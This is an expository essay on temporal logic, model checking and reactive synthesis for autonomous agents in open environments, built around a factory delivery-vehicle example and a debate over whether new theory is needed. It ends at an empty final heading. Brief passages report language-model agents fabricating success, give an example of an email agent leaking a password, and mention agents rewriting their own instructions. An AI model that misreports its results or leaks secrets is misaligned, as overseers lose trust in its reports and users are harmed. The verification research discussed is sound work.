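# Do autonomous agents in open environments need new theories of specification and verification?

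## How are systems specified and checked, and what does the theory take for granted?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a system behaves as its designers require. Engineers state the acceptable behaviour in a precise language, model the system mathematically, and then prove, usually by algorithm, that every behaviour of the model is acceptable. Researchers developed these methods for computer programs and digital circuits, and have since applied them to machines that act with little supervision. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists case studies on pilotless aircraft, surgical robots, a domestic assistant and a driverless car.

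An agent is a system that observes its environment, chooses actions and pursues goals with little human intervention. Its environment is everything it interacts with but does not control, including people and other agents. An environment is open when nobody could list all its objects, events and participants at design time. Researchers disagree about whether the existing theory of specification and verification can serve for agents in open environments.

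Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, use the example of a self-driving vehicle that makes deliveries on a factory floor and in the plant's yard, where people, equipment and other vehicles move about. The vehicle might splash someone as it crosses a puddle, startle a worker by quietly appearing beside them, or get caught in a loose cable. A much simplified version of the example has two requirements: the vehicle must never hit a person, and it must keep making deliveries. The first task is to turn requirements, which are what people want from an agent, into a specification, which is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable.

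### States, models and traces

A state is a snapshot of whatever matters for the question at hand, such as where the vehicle is and whether someone is standing in front of it. A model consists of the possible states and the steps between them. The model in Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) has only a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and an initial state. He remarked that this definition is general enough to cover programs that handle data, programs that drive robots, and even biological systems, provided they change in discrete steps.

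Later authors add labels to this. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) defines a "labelled transition system" as a tuple (S, Act, →, I, AP, L). S is the set of states, Act is the set of actions, and I is the set of initial states. The relation → relates a state and an action to each possible next state. AP is a set of atomic propositions, or basic statements such as "the traffic light is green", and L maps each state to the propositions that are true in it.

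A small model of the delivery vehicle needs five states. The vehicle starts in *loading*, then goes to *driving*. From there it enters *delivering* when it arrives, or *waiting* if someone steps into its path. It may stay in *waiting* for any number of steps, since the person may not move, and it returns to *driving* once the path is clear. After *delivering* it goes back to *loading*. It could enter the fifth state, *collided*, only by moving on while someone stood in its path. The braking rule forbids this, so no step in the model leads there. Three propositions are enough: *hit* is true only in *collided*, *deliver* only in *delivering*, and *blocked* only in *waiting*.

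The fork after *driving* represents the effect of the yard. The vehicle does the same thing each time, but the people around it determine what happens next. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues recommend using one action with several possible outcomes to model environment behaviour that the system cannot control. The fork assigns no probabilities to the two continuations, and a proof has to cover both.

A trace is one run of the system, written as a sequence of states or events. If nobody ever gets in the way, the vehicle's run is *loading, driving, delivering*, repeated forever. The logic below uses only each state's label, which is the set of propositions true in that state, so the same run becomes {}, {}, {*deliver*}, repeated forever.

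### Systems that do not finish

The early theory of program correctness dealt with programs that take an input, produce an output and halt. A sorting program, for example, is correct if it halts and returns its input list in sorted order. Pnueli objected that this leaves out operating systems and real-time programs, for which halting is an abnormal event. An operating system has to keep responding to requests, which is why the theory lets a run go on without end.

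*On the Development of Reactive Systems* (Harel and Pnueli, 1985) introduced the term "reactive systems" for a broad class of systems whose behaviour was hard to describe satisfactorily. Manna and Pnueli define a reactive system as one that maintains an ongoing interaction with its environment, as opposed to computing a final value on termination. The delivery vehicle is a reactive system because it produces behaviour over time and no final answer that anyone could inspect.

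Even when each component of a system does a well-understood job, it can be hard to state what the whole should do in response to every sequence of events. In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel recalls consulting for Israel Aircraft Industries from December 1982 on the electronics of a fighter aircraft. The radar engineers could give him the exact algorithm for measuring the distance to a target. When he asked what happened if the pilot pressed a certain button on the stick, the team found a clause in a two-volume specification, with some 900 or 1,000 pages in each volume. When he asked whether that still held with a missile locked on a ground target, they found a clause in the other volume that gave a different answer. By the fifth or sixth question they were often unsure and telephoned the air force, and by the eighth or ninth the air force often did not know either.

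### Linear temporal logic

Pnueli proposed describing such behavior with a logic of time. He reduced the prevailing notions of correctness to two: invariance, where a property holds throughout a run, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will follow sooner or later. The version generally used today is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas combine atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "if … then") and operators that refer to later points in the trace.

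| Formula | Reading | For the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| □p | always p | □¬*hit*: it never hits a person |
| ◇p | eventually p | ◇*deliver*: it makes at least one delivery |
| □◇p | infinitely often p | □◇*deliver*: it never stops making deliveries |
| ◇□p | from some point on, always p | ◇□¬*blocked*: after a while nobody gets in its way again |
| □(p → ◇q) | every p has a q at the same time or later | □(*order* → ◇*deliver*): a delivery follows every order |

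A proposition is true of a trace if it is true in the first state. The formula ○φ ("next φ") is true of a trace if φ is true of what remains after the first state is removed. The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ holds at some position and φ holds at every position before it. The other two operators follow from these. The formula ◇φ means *true* U φ, and □φ means ¬◇¬φ, since φ always holds exactly when it never fails. A system satisfies a formula if all its traces do.

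The specification of the vehicle is then

□¬*hit* ∧ □◇*deliver*

The second half of the formula, □◇*deliver*, requires that at every point of the run (□) there is a delivery then or later (◇), so there is never a last delivery. With only ◇*deliver*, the vehicle could make one delivery and then stay idle forever. Requiring only □¬*hit* would not be enough either, because the vehicle could satisfy it by never leaving its bay.

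A single proposition can stand for a complicated condition. For a driverless car, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write the rule against collisions as □(FP(x, θ) ∩ Obs = ∅), where FP(x, θ) is the ground the car covers at position x and heading θ, and Obs is the ground that other vehicles and obstacles cover. The temporal part is the same as in □¬*hit*. The logic treats the geometric condition in parentheses as a single statement that is true or false in each state.

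### Safety and liveness

The two halves of the specification differ in how they can fail. If the vehicle hits someone, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can make □¬*hit* true of that run. Properties like this, whose every violation shows in a finite part of the run, are called safety properties. Informally, they require that something bad never happens.

□◇*deliver* is a liveness property, which informally means that something good eventually happens. However long the vehicle has stood still, the run could still continue with infinitely many deliveries, so no finite record can prove a violation. Someone watching the yard could report a collision as soon as it occurred, but even after watching the vehicle stand idle for a year, they could not conclude that it had violated □◇*deliver*.

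The formula allows a delivery to take a year, which no factory would accept. The usual remedy is a deadline. "A delivery follows every order within an hour" is a safety property, because a violation can be observed once the hour is up. But someone has to choose the deadline, and the model has to keep track of time. Pnueli knew that engineers would care whether a system responds in ten milliseconds or ten seconds, but he set such questions aside to keep the logic simpler. An unbounded "eventually" is often good enough at the design stage, where the aim is to find out whether a system can get stuck.

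### How model checking works

Testing shows only what happened in the runs someone tried. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a bug that such trials could easily miss. A driverless car had a planner that chose its path and a safety function that braked hard when the car strayed from the path and came too near an obstacle. It also had a controller that limited the rate of steering at low speed to protect the mechanism. Each was sensible on its own. On a tight turn into traffic, with a concrete barrier opposite, the car could not steer fast enough to keep to its path, so it headed for the barrier and braked. The lower speed tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection.

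Model checking is an algorithm that decides whether every run of a model meets a specification. It looks for a run that does not. The checker first negates the formula. For the vehicle's second requirement the negation is ◇□¬*deliver*, which means that from some point on no delivery takes place. The checker then translates the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite traces and accepts a trace if it can pass through one of its accepting states infinitely often. The automaton for ◇□¬*deliver* needs two states. It can stay in the first whatever it reads. The second, which is accepting, represents the time after the last delivery. The automaton can move there at any step, but can remain there only while no delivery occurs.

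Next the checker runs the model and the automaton in step, as a product whose states each pair one model state with one automaton state. Because there are only finitely many pairs, the checker can find an infinite run that violates the specification by searching for a path from the start to a pair whose automaton state is accepting, and a cycle from that pair back to itself. If it finds them, it returns them as a counterexample. If none exist, the search has proved that no run of the model violates the specification.

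For the delivery vehicle, the first requirement passes, since no path leads to *collided*. The second fails. The counterexample is *loading, driving, waiting, waiting, waiting* and so on for ever: someone has stepped into the path and does not leave. The vehicle has done nothing wrong, and the fault, if it is one, lies in having promised deliveries whatever people do. An engineer might therefore add an assumption about the yard, that the path is clear infinitely often, and check

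□◇¬*blocked* → □◇*deliver*

This assumption is also too weak. In the new counterexample, the vehicle alternates between *driving* and *waiting* because somebody steps out again each time it moves off. The path is clear infinitely often, but no package arrives. The engineer needs the stronger assumption that, on each trip, the path eventually stays clear long enough for the vehicle to arrive. Pnueli made a similar assumption in 1977, when he required the scheduler of a parallel program to be fair, so that no processor that is ready to run waits forever.

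Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a case from Alice, a driverless car that the California Institute of Technology built for the Urban Challenge, a contest held by the US defence agency DARPA. The organisers could send the car three emergency commands: pause, run and disable. The team wrote seven LTL requirements for the software that handled them. One was that after a disable command the car must eventually reach its disabled state with full brakes and stay there (an "eventually always" requirement). They checked a model of the software with a program called Spin, and an early version failed. The counterexample led the team to three unwritten assumptions, one of which was that the software ran at least once for each command. Under these assumptions Spin verified all seven requirements. The team then changed the car's software to queue the commands. Without the queue, the software would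 have missed a pause that arrived in the middle of a processing cycle and was immediately followed by a run command, and the car would not have stopped.

Size is the obstacle to wider use of model checking. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, though formulas are usually short. The search takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the product. Each state of a system is a combination of the states of its parts, so the number of states multiplies with each new part. Twenty people in the yard, each in one of fifty places, already give about 10³⁴ arrangements. Model checkers reduce the work by compressing the set of states, skipping runs that differ only in an irrelevant ordering of events, and building the product piece by piece during the search. Even so, engineers mostly check a simplified model, or one component at a time. Other algorithms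 use the same kind of model to compute the vehicle's rules from the specification, instead of checking rules that an engineer has written.

### The standard assumptions

All of this depends on conditions that specialists seldom state because they are so familiar. Harel and colleagues are among those who doubt that agents in open environments meet these conditions. Five of the conditions matter most.

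- The states and events form a fixed list. The modeller chooses S, Act and AP before the analysis begins, and a trace can contain nothing else. The five-state model has a place for a person in the path and none for a loose cable. A modeller who thinks of the cable can add it, and the analysis then starts again on the larger list.

- Every proposition has a definite truth value in every state. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues define a proposition as a statement that is "either true or false, but not both". So *hit* holds or does not hold, with no degrees and no borderline cases, and a whole trace likewise satisfies the formula or violates it. The truth value concerns the state itself, whatever the vehicle's cameras may have registered. There are richer models for limited sensors and for chance, which the same authors arrange in a sequence of increasing generality.

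- The system does not change. The relation → is the same at the millionth step as at the first. The vehicle may have memory, as long as the model includes the contents of that memory among its states. If it learns new behaviour or receives new software, either the model already contained the result as a possibility or the proof was about a different vehicle.

- Someone supplies the specification in advance. The formula is an input to the algorithm, on the same footing as the model. The checker compares the two and has no means of telling whether □◇*deliver* is what the factory's owner wanted. In the case of the fighter aircraft, engineers and customer would first have had to settle what the button does in all circumstances.

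- The model matches the world. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues are explicit that the guarantees concern the model, and carry over to the actual system only so far as its execution respects the model. In the five-state model, a person who steps into the path always does so early enough for the vehicle to stop. The proof of □¬*hit* depends on this and cannot confirm it; for that, somebody has to measure the brakes and watch how people walk in the yard.

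## What do critics say is missing from existing theory, and who disagrees?

Harel and colleagues argue that engineers cannot make the next generation of autonomous systems trustworthy just by adding sensors, safety features and test cases to current practice. They say the field needs a common foundation, which they propose to call "autonomics". Two of them helped found the theory they criticise. David Harel was Pnueli's co-author on reactive systems, and Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on model checking.

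### Five functions of autonomous behaviour

On their definition, an agent behaves autonomously if it performs five functions with little or no intervention from people. Sifakis had described much the same five in *Autonomous Systems: An Architectural Characterization* (2019). In the case of the delivery vehicle:

- Perception turns signals from cameras, microphones and radar into information, such as that a person is standing ahead.
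- Model update uses this information to keep a model of the yard current while the vehicle works.
- Goal management selects the goals that matter in the present situation, such as finishing a delivery or recharging.
- Planning computes a sequence of actions that serves the selected goals.
- Self-adaptation adjusts the goals, and the way the vehicle selects and plans for them, in the light of experience.

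In the five-state model, an engineer did most of this work beforehand by choosing the states, writing the two goals and setting the braking rule. An agent with all five functions revises its own model, goals and rules as it operates.

Harel and colleagues give the example of a valet-parking robot, a modest machine compared with a driverless car. Customers could fairly ask whether it would notice a child left in the car or a dog underneath it, and what it would do next. Engineers would have to give assurances even about dangerous situations that none of them had thought of. The three challenges in doing this are specifying behaviour, analysing it, and combining handwritten software with machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples.

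### What a specification leaves out

The challenge of specification affects existing theory most directly, because a model checker takes the specification as given. Some events are missing from the specification because nobody foresaw them. Harel and colleagues suggest that when the vehicle sees an object it cannot recognise, it send a picture to a server, which could identify the object or send instructions. They also want shared vocabularies for each field of use, recording what each kind of object does and what one can do with it. These vocabularies would lengthen the list of known objects, but the vehicle would still depend on a list. An engineer could add a catch-all proposition, *unknown*, and a rule that the vehicle stops whenever it is true. Existing theory can handle that rule, but the vehicle would also stop for harmless objects it did not recognise, such as a windblown bag. The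 rule would not help with another example from Harel and colleagues, in which a worker drops a contact lens that the vehicle cannot see.

Goals can also conflict. The owner of a chemical plant may want the vehicle to pass a stop sign, carefully, when a delivery is very urgent, while the manufacturer has programmed it always to obey the law. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found a similar conflict in Singapore's official driving handbooks. One rule advises drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. Suppose a specification requires a driverless car to follow both rules and reach its destination, but a parked vehicle leaves too little room to pass at that distance without crossing the line. Every run then violates the specification, and the verdict is the same whether the car crosses the line by ten centimetres or hits the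 parked vehicle.

Harel and colleagues propose starting by giving goals weights and priorities. They accept that whether behaviour is desirable may be a matter of degree, and they cite existing work on logics with degrees of satisfaction. Finding the weights is harder. Harel and colleagues doubt that stakeholders can prescribe in advance what an autonomous agent should do in each case, and a logic cannot produce agreement among them.

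Other problems become apparent only when someone watches the system run. A vehicle may repeat its path so precisely that it wears a groove in the floor or the grass. Every run meets the specification because nobody wrote a requirement about wear. An engineer who has seen the groove can easily add one, such as a limit on daily passes over the same patch of ground. Harel and colleagues, however, see no clear way to write a formal "trouble ticket" for behaviour that an observer noticed but the specification does not cover. Detecting such behaviour automatically is even harder, since the program would need some criterion for which of countless unplanned regularities are worth reporting.

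Finally, specifications change while the agent works. When emergency repairs block the usual route, a worker may tell the vehicle to use the ramp behind a particular building. The vehicle might also change its own goals. In one of the critics' examples, a vehicle discovers that a key user cannot travel and arranges a teleconference instead. Requiring each stretch of a run to satisfy the specification then in force would extend the theory to cover safety properties, but not □◇*deliver*, which no finite stretch can violate. A vehicle given new specifications every hour could stand idle forever without violating any of them.

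Roboticists had begun to loosen the assumption of a fixed model before Harel and colleagues wrote. Luckcuck and colleagues found that the standard methods were still common in the 63 papers at the core of their survey, with 33 modelling the system by states and transitions and 27 stating its properties in temporal logic. But one group kept separate models for a robot's modes of operation and swapped them during execution. Another updated a Büchi automaton of the robot's environment as new information arrived, and searched it again to revise the controller. In both cases, the established methods applied to each successive model.

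### Analysis and machine learning

Harel and colleagues' second challenge is analysis, which for them includes simulation and testing as well as proof. They imagine placing two posts in the vehicle's way, with a gap barely wider than the vehicle. If it drives between them, a tester may conclude that it judged the gap correctly, but it may have misclassified one of the posts. The tester therefore needs a record of how the vehicle classified the posts as well as how it moved.

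The third challenge is that learned components have no obvious place for a rule. An engineer can easily build a switch that turns off at 80 degrees, but it is unclear how to give the same requirement to a neural network that learns from examples of overheating. One suggestion is to wrap the learned component in handwritten rules that limit what it may do. Another is to build complete learned and handwritten solutions and combine their outputs by voting.

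Most of what they ask for is engineering. The foundation would include recommended methods, tools, open-source examples and help for designers choosing among alternatives, and at first it should leave well-accepted engineering principles unchanged. They also ask for two pieces of theory. One is a rigorous account of heterogeneous specifications that covers single agents, system-wide goals and emergent properties together. The other is a theory of how to break learned components into meaningful parts. They do not show that existing mathematics cannot provide either.

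### Two further calls for new theory

Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Assured Autonomy*, their report on three workshops for academia, industry and government, that assurance, or justifying confidence in a system, needs "a major re-think". For verification, they call for new forms of requirement specification, new abstractions and new algorithms. Yet they expect engineers to need a range of methods. An engineer might prove properties of the control module, gather statistical evidence about a perception module built from neural networks, and then combine the two results into one guarantee for the whole system. The largest change they propose is for engineers to verify a design provisionally, then keep re-validating its assumptions and revising it, because the knowledge assumed in a proof changes at run time.

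Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, are more specific about where existing theory stops applying. They work at IBM on language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses the actions, usually calls to software tools. An operating system gives programs guarantees they could not provide themselves, such as that one program cannot overwrite another's memory. Steinder and Franke ask which of these guarantees still hold when the program is an agent, and divide the failures into two groups.

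Structural gaps arise because agents act on the outside world, often irreversibly, by sending emails or moving money. The paper's proposal for these is to extend known mechanisms, such as transactions with a planned way to compensate for each step. The other gaps arise because a language model draws its behaviour from a probability distribution. According to the paper, these "require new formal foundations". One example is memory. An operating system that runs short of memory can discard the data that a program has gone longest without using, because recently used data is more likely to be needed again. A language-model agent also has limited room for text, but a fact from its first step may become critical at its nineteenth, and no theory yet determines what it should discard. Another example is honesty. An operating system trusts a program's report that it has succeeded or failed, but researchers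 have observed agents fabricating success.

Steinder and Franke propose thirteen basic mechanisms and mark six as needing formal theory without direct precedent, where precedent means earlier operating systems and cloud platforms. For policies on agent behaviour, they themselves cite probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a random model meets a specification, and a temporal logic of obligations as promising beginnings. Randomness alone is therefore not enough to show that new theory is needed. Their better evidence is that in some cases, such as deciding which text an agent should discard, nobody has defined what a correct choice would be.

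### The case for adaptation

Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, study the same kind of agent but conclude that established ideas about programs should be "adapted rather than reinvented". They compare the model's randomness to the unpredictability of a thread scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which strand of a concurrent program runs next. Programmers cannot predict the scheduler's choices, so they constrain them and reason about every order that remains possible. Engineers can likewise restrict which tools an agent may call, whatever text the model produces. The comparison works well for prohibiting actions but helps less with ensuring success, because an agent confined to harmless actions may still choose a useless one.

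Many of the rules they collect from current work fit familiar logics. One is that an agent may not delete a resource that it has not first shown it owns. In LTL this is

(¬*delete* U *owns*) ∨ □¬*delete*

Barke and Murali also show what happens when the list of events is too short. In their example, an agent that is allowed to answer emails reads a message, leaks a password and then replies. A checker that recognizes only reading and sending will find nothing wrong. Barke and Murali suggest forbidding every action that the specification does not expressly allow. This partly addresses the problem of unforeseen events, because engineers can often list an agent's own actions even when they cannot list what the environment may do.

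Still, they name three assumptions that do not fully hold for agents. The first is that the program stays the same, but an agent may rewrite its own memory, plans, instructions or code. The second is that predicates have deterministic interpretations, but whether food is "rotten" may depend on a fallible model's judgement. Both correspond to standard assumptions of model checking. The third is that each run has one canonical abstraction, meaning one correct way to turn it into a trace.

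Their example concerns a resource that no agent may acquire twice without a release in between. As a formula:

□(*acquire* → ○((¬*acquire* U *release*) ∨ □¬*acquire*))

A parent agent acquires a resource, such as a file, and delegates the work on it to a sub-agent. The log could record the parent releasing it either at the handover or when the sub-agent finishes.

| What happens | Log with release at the handover | Log with release at the end |
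|---|---|---|
| Parent takes the file | *acquire* (parent) | *acquire* (parent) |
| Parent delegates to sub-agent | *release* (parent), *acquire* (sub-agent) | *acquire* (sub-agent) |
| Sub-agent finishes | *release* (sub-agent) | *release* (sub-agent), *release* (parent) |
| Verdict | satisfied | violated |

Both columns use the same formula and the same run, but the verdicts differ because the rule for writing the log differs. Barke and Murali conclude that this rule needs its own formal definition. In this case, an engineer could also log the delegation as a separate event and state whether a sub-agent shares its parent's claim. That repair is harder when agents decide for themselves how to divide the work, because nobody can then determine in advance which events need names.

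Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take the same side, although one of them, Ufuk Topcu, chaired the *Assured Autonomy* workshops. Their list of open problems includes reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and limited information. Most of the methods they review assume that sensors and communication channels work perfectly. They ask how little information an agent needs to remain safe, and how existing methods could account for distorted information. They also list privacy, the explanation of formal results, and certification. In each case they expect progress to come from combining formal methods with other fields, and they do not propose to replace models or temporal logic.

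### What would count as a new foundation?

Both sides use words such as "foundation" loosely, but two precedents help make the question precise. The first is Pnueli's temporal logic, which can distinguish an operating system that answers every request from one that runs forever and ignores them all. The older theory could not, because it defined correctness by a program's final answer.

The second precedent comes from computer security. Suppose the delivery vehicle sometimes carries a secret prototype, and the factory doesn't want anyone watching the yard to know when. A leaky vehicle always takes the back route with a prototype and the front route without one, so it has two possible traces. A secure vehicle picks its route by coin toss whatever it carries, so it has four, including both of the leaky vehicle's. Since an LTL formula has to hold of every trace, any formula that is true of the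 secure vehicle is also true of the leaky one. No formula can therefore be true of the secure vehicle and false of the leaky one, and the same limit applies to any specification that consists of a set of acceptable traces. Adding a new proposition, *leaks*, would not help, because whether a run leaks depends on which other runs were possible.

In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider solved this by treating a specification as a set of sets of traces. Each member is the complete behaviour of one acceptable system, and a system meets the specification if its own set of traces is a member. The factory can require that for every run with a prototype there is a run without one that looks the same from the yard. Later researchers developed HyperLTL, which extends LTL with quantifiers over traces, to express such requirements. Barke and Murali include it in their table of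 specifications for language-model agents, as a way to require that an agent's output not depend on content from an untrusted source.

In both precedents, someone produced two systems, one acceptable and one not, that no specification of the old kind could tell apart, however much detail the states contained. The remedy was a new kind of mathematical object and a new meaning for "the system meets its specification". Critics who claim that open environments need new theory should be able to produce such a pair that today's theory, including hyperproperties and probabilistic models, cannot tell apart. An idea that adds states or events to a known model, or joins two known methods, is an extension of existing theory, not a new one, however useful it is.

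A theory can pass the test even if its mathematics is familiar. Pnueli, for example, adapted tense logics that philosophers had developed. A theory can also pass if old tools can do some of the checking, as they can for the many hyperproperties that reduce to ordinary safety properties of two copies of the system running side by side.

A limit on computation does not show that theory is missing. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues computed a driving policy for a car among traffic lights and a wandering pedestrian. On a small grid of streets, the simplest version of their model had 2,916 states, and the computation took 51 seconds. On the next larger grid, that version had 708,588 states and the computation timed out, although the theory covered both grids.

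### The concepts in dispute

1. Correct behaviour towards events that are not in the model's vocabulary.
2. A guarantee that says something useful after its assumptions about the environment have failed.
3. An ordering of runs when goals compete and no run satisfies them all.
4. Emergent behaviour, which meets the specification and which people reject once they see it.
5. Satisfaction of a specification that changes during the run, including its liveness properties.
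6. Correctness of an agent that rewrites its own plans, instructions or code.
7. Propositions whose truth depends on a fallible judgement, often because people have stated them in natural language.
8. A rule for turning runs into traces, where different reasonable rules give opposite verdicts.
9. Correct choice for an agent whose behaviour is random, where the probabilities may be unknown and nobody has defined the best choice.
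10. What an agent itself aims at, as distinct from what it does or reports.

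## Can a controller be computed that meets its specification whatever the environment does?

The five-state model of the delivery vehicle shows two possible continuations after *driving*, but not what decides between them. In the verification literature, an open system's behaviour depends on an environment it does not control, whereas a closed system makes all its own choices. An open system need not operate in an open environment, because the events that affect it may still come from a fixed list.

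### Checking an open system

The distinction doesn't affect how an LTL specification is checked, because the formula has to hold on every trace. If the people in the yard do less than the model allows, some traces disappear and the formula still holds on the rest.

Requirements about what remains possible are another matter. The owner may want to be sure that the vehicle never gets into a position from which it can no longer deliver. LTL cannot express this, because it looks at one trace at a time and the requirement concerns the choices that branch off from each state. A branching-time logic such as CTL adds two quantifiers over continuations, ∀ ("on every continuation") and ∃ ("on some continuation"). The requirement becomes

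∀□∃◇*deliver*

The five-state model satisfies this formula, because even from *waiting* there is a continuation in which the path clears and the vehicle arrives. But the vehicle cannot make this happen, and if the person never leaves, the delivery is never made.

Orna Kupferman, Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper introduced module checking to deal with this. Module checking determines whether the system satisfies the formula for all possible environments (*New results on pushdown module checking with imperfect information*, 2011). *Enriched MU-Calculi Module Checking* (2008) defines a module as a tuple ⟨Wₛ, Wₑ, W₀, R, L⟩. The system chooses the next step in the states Wₛ, and the environment chooses it in the states Wₑ. W₀, R and L are the initial states, steps and labels, as in an ordinary transition system. For the delivery vehicle, *driving* and *waiting* belong to Wₑ.

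To check a module, one unrolls it into a tree of all its continuations. The environment may cut off any branches that start at its own states, as long as it leaves at least one at each. The module satisfies the formula only if every resulting tree does. If a person steps out and never moves, the corresponding tree has *waiting* lead only to *waiting*. No delivery follows, so the vehicle fails.

A second vehicle with the same five states that decides for itself whether to wait would pass, because no environment can remove any of its options. An ordinary model checker returns the same result for both vehicles. An engineer could add a label for who decides, but the usual meaning of the formula would not depend on it. Distinguishing the vehicles required changing the meaning of "the system satisfies the formula", which researchers did in the 1990s. Checking a CTL formula takes polynomial time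 under the usual meaning, while module checking, which uses the new one, can take time exponential in the formula's length.

### Church's problem

Checking requires an existing controller, whereas reactive synthesis computes one that meets a specification against every permitted behaviour of the environment, or shows that none exists. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing a circuit from a logical specification of how its outputs should respond to its inputs. Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969, and in 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied the version with LTL specifications.

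The modern definition is a game between the system and its environment. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) divides the atomic propositions into those the environment sets and those the system sets. In each step, the environment usually chooses first and the system responds. Their choices go on forever and form an infinite trace, and the system wins if that trace satisfies the formula. A strategy is a rule that determines the system's response from everything that has happened so far, and a winning strategy produces a satisfying trace whatever the environment chooses. The specification is realizable if the system has a winning strategy.

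A specification can be consistent and still be unrealizable. Suppose the environment issues requests r and the system issues grants g. The formula □(r ↔ ○g) requires a grant exactly one step after each request, and a controller can satisfy it by remembering whether a request has just arrived. The formula □(g ↔ ○r) instead requires a grant exactly one step before each request. Many traces satisfy this formula, but no controller can guarantee it, because the controller would have to know in advance whether a request will come next.

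### The vehicle as a game

Reduce the delivery vehicle to two propositions. In each step the environment sets p, which is true if a person is in the lane. The vehicle sees p and then sets g, which is true if it goes. It must never go while someone is in the lane, and it must never stop going for good:

□(p → ¬g) ∧ □◇g

This specification is unrealizable because a person may stand in the lane forever, and the vehicle would then have to hit them or stay put. The environment's rule "always set p" is a counter-strategy, which *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines as an environment strategy that leads to a violation whatever strategy the system uses.

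An engineer might add the assumption that the lane is clear infinitely often:

□(p → ¬g) ∧ (□◇¬p → □◇g)

The safety rule is outside the implication, so the vehicle has to obey it even if the assumption is false. The vehicle can now meet the specification, whatever the environment does, by going exactly when p is false. It then never goes while someone is there, and it goes infinitely often if the lane is clear infinitely often.

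That solution is easy to guess, but a synthesis program has to calculate it. The program first turns the formula into an automaton that tracks the play against it. The Büchi automaton from model checking is unsuitable because it may guess that the last delivery has just taken place, and in a game, whether that guess is right depends on moves the environment has not yet made. The automaton's state must follow from the play so far, so the automaton must be deterministic, with exactly one next state for each combination of p and g.

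The usual choice is a parity automaton. Each state carries a number, and the system wins if the largest number that recurs infinitely often is even. For the specification with the assumption, four states are enough:

| State | Person in lane (p) | Vehicle goes (g) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *moving* | no | yes | 2 |
| *idle* | no | no | 1 |
| *held* | yes | no | 0 |
| *unsafe* | yes | yes | 1, and the play never leaves |

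If the vehicle moves infinitely often, the largest recurring number is 2 and the vehicle wins. If it stops moving although the lane keeps clearing, the largest is 1 and it loses. If from some point on the person never leaves, only 0 recurs, and the vehicle wins because the assumption has failed. If the specification omits the assumption, *held* has the number 1 instead of 0.

### Computing who wins

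The algorithm rests on one operation, the controllable predecessor. For a set S of states, CPre(S) contains every state from which the vehicle can make sure that the next state is in S:

CPre(S) = {s : for every p there is a g such that the next state is in S}

The order "for every … there is" means that the environment moves first and the vehicle responds. Until the play reaches *unsafe*, the next state depends only on the new values of p and g. So if S contains *held* and at least one of *moving* and *idle*, the vehicle can force the play into S from every safe state. If S lacks *held*, the environment can keep the play out of S by setting p.

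How we repeat the operation depends on the goal. To find where the vehicle can stay safe for ever, we start with all the safe states and repeatedly remove any that are not in CPre of the current set, until there are none left to remove. The first round removes nothing from {*moving*, *idle*, *held*}, because the vehicle can always answer with ¬g, so staying safe is realizable by never going. To find where the vehicle can force a visit to some target, we start with the target and repeatedly add every state in CPre of the current set, until there are none left to add. Each calculation ends at a fixed point, a set that another round leaves unchanged.

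To go infinitely often, the vehicle must be able to reach *moving* and, from there, reach it again, so the calculation nests one fixed point inside the other. Without the assumption, the inner calculation starts from {*moving*} and adds nothing, because CPre({*moving*}) is empty. The outer calculation then removes *moving* because the vehicle cannot get back from it to this set, which leaves no winning states.

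With the assumption, the vehicle can also win by remaining in *held*. It can keep the play inside the set {*moving*, *held*} for ever: if a person is in the lane, it stays put and is in *held*; otherwise, it goes and is in *moving*. Every such play either returns to *moving* infinitely often or stays in *held* from some point on, and the vehicle wins in both cases. It can enter the set from *idle* in one step, so all three safe states are winning.

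The calculation also produces the strategy, because in each state the program keeps an answer that led into the winning set, here "set g to the opposite of p". The result is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on its state and the current input. This one needs a single state. In larger problems the states of the automaton serve as the controller's memory. A state often has several correct answers, and Křetínský and colleagues use this freedom to search for a small machine.

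Synthesis also exposes assumptions that are too weak, as model checking did for the five-state model. Suppose a trip takes two steps, so the vehicle must go twice in a row infinitely often, written □◇(g ∧ ○g). If the engineer still assumes only □◇¬p, a synthesis program would report that the specification is unrealizable and return a counter-strategy in which a person steps out at every second moment. This result holds for every controller, whereas model checking showed only that one controller fails.

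### Seeing before acting

Whether a controller exists depends on the order of moves as well as the formula. Suppose the vehicle must commit to going or staying before it learns whether someone is in the lane. Such a controller is a Moore machine, whose output depends only on its current state. This order swaps the quantifiers in the controllable predecessor, so the vehicle needs one value of g that is safe for every p, and only "stay" qualifies. The vehicle can therefore meet the safety rule only by never moving. Assuming that the lane is clear infinitely often does not help, because the vehicle never knows in advance when it will be clear.

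The problem can be solved by giving the vehicle advance warning of people entering the lane. Let a be true when the vehicle sees someone at the edge of the lane, and assume □(○p → a), which means that anyone in the lane at the next step is visible now. The vehicle can then go in the next step exactly when a is false now. The second assumption must also change. Someone who stands at the edge all day keeps a true without ever stepping out, so the engineer must assume that the edge is clear infinitely often. Whether people are visible one step before they enter the lane depends on the cameras, the vehicle's speed and the corners of the buildings.

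### Winning for the wrong reason

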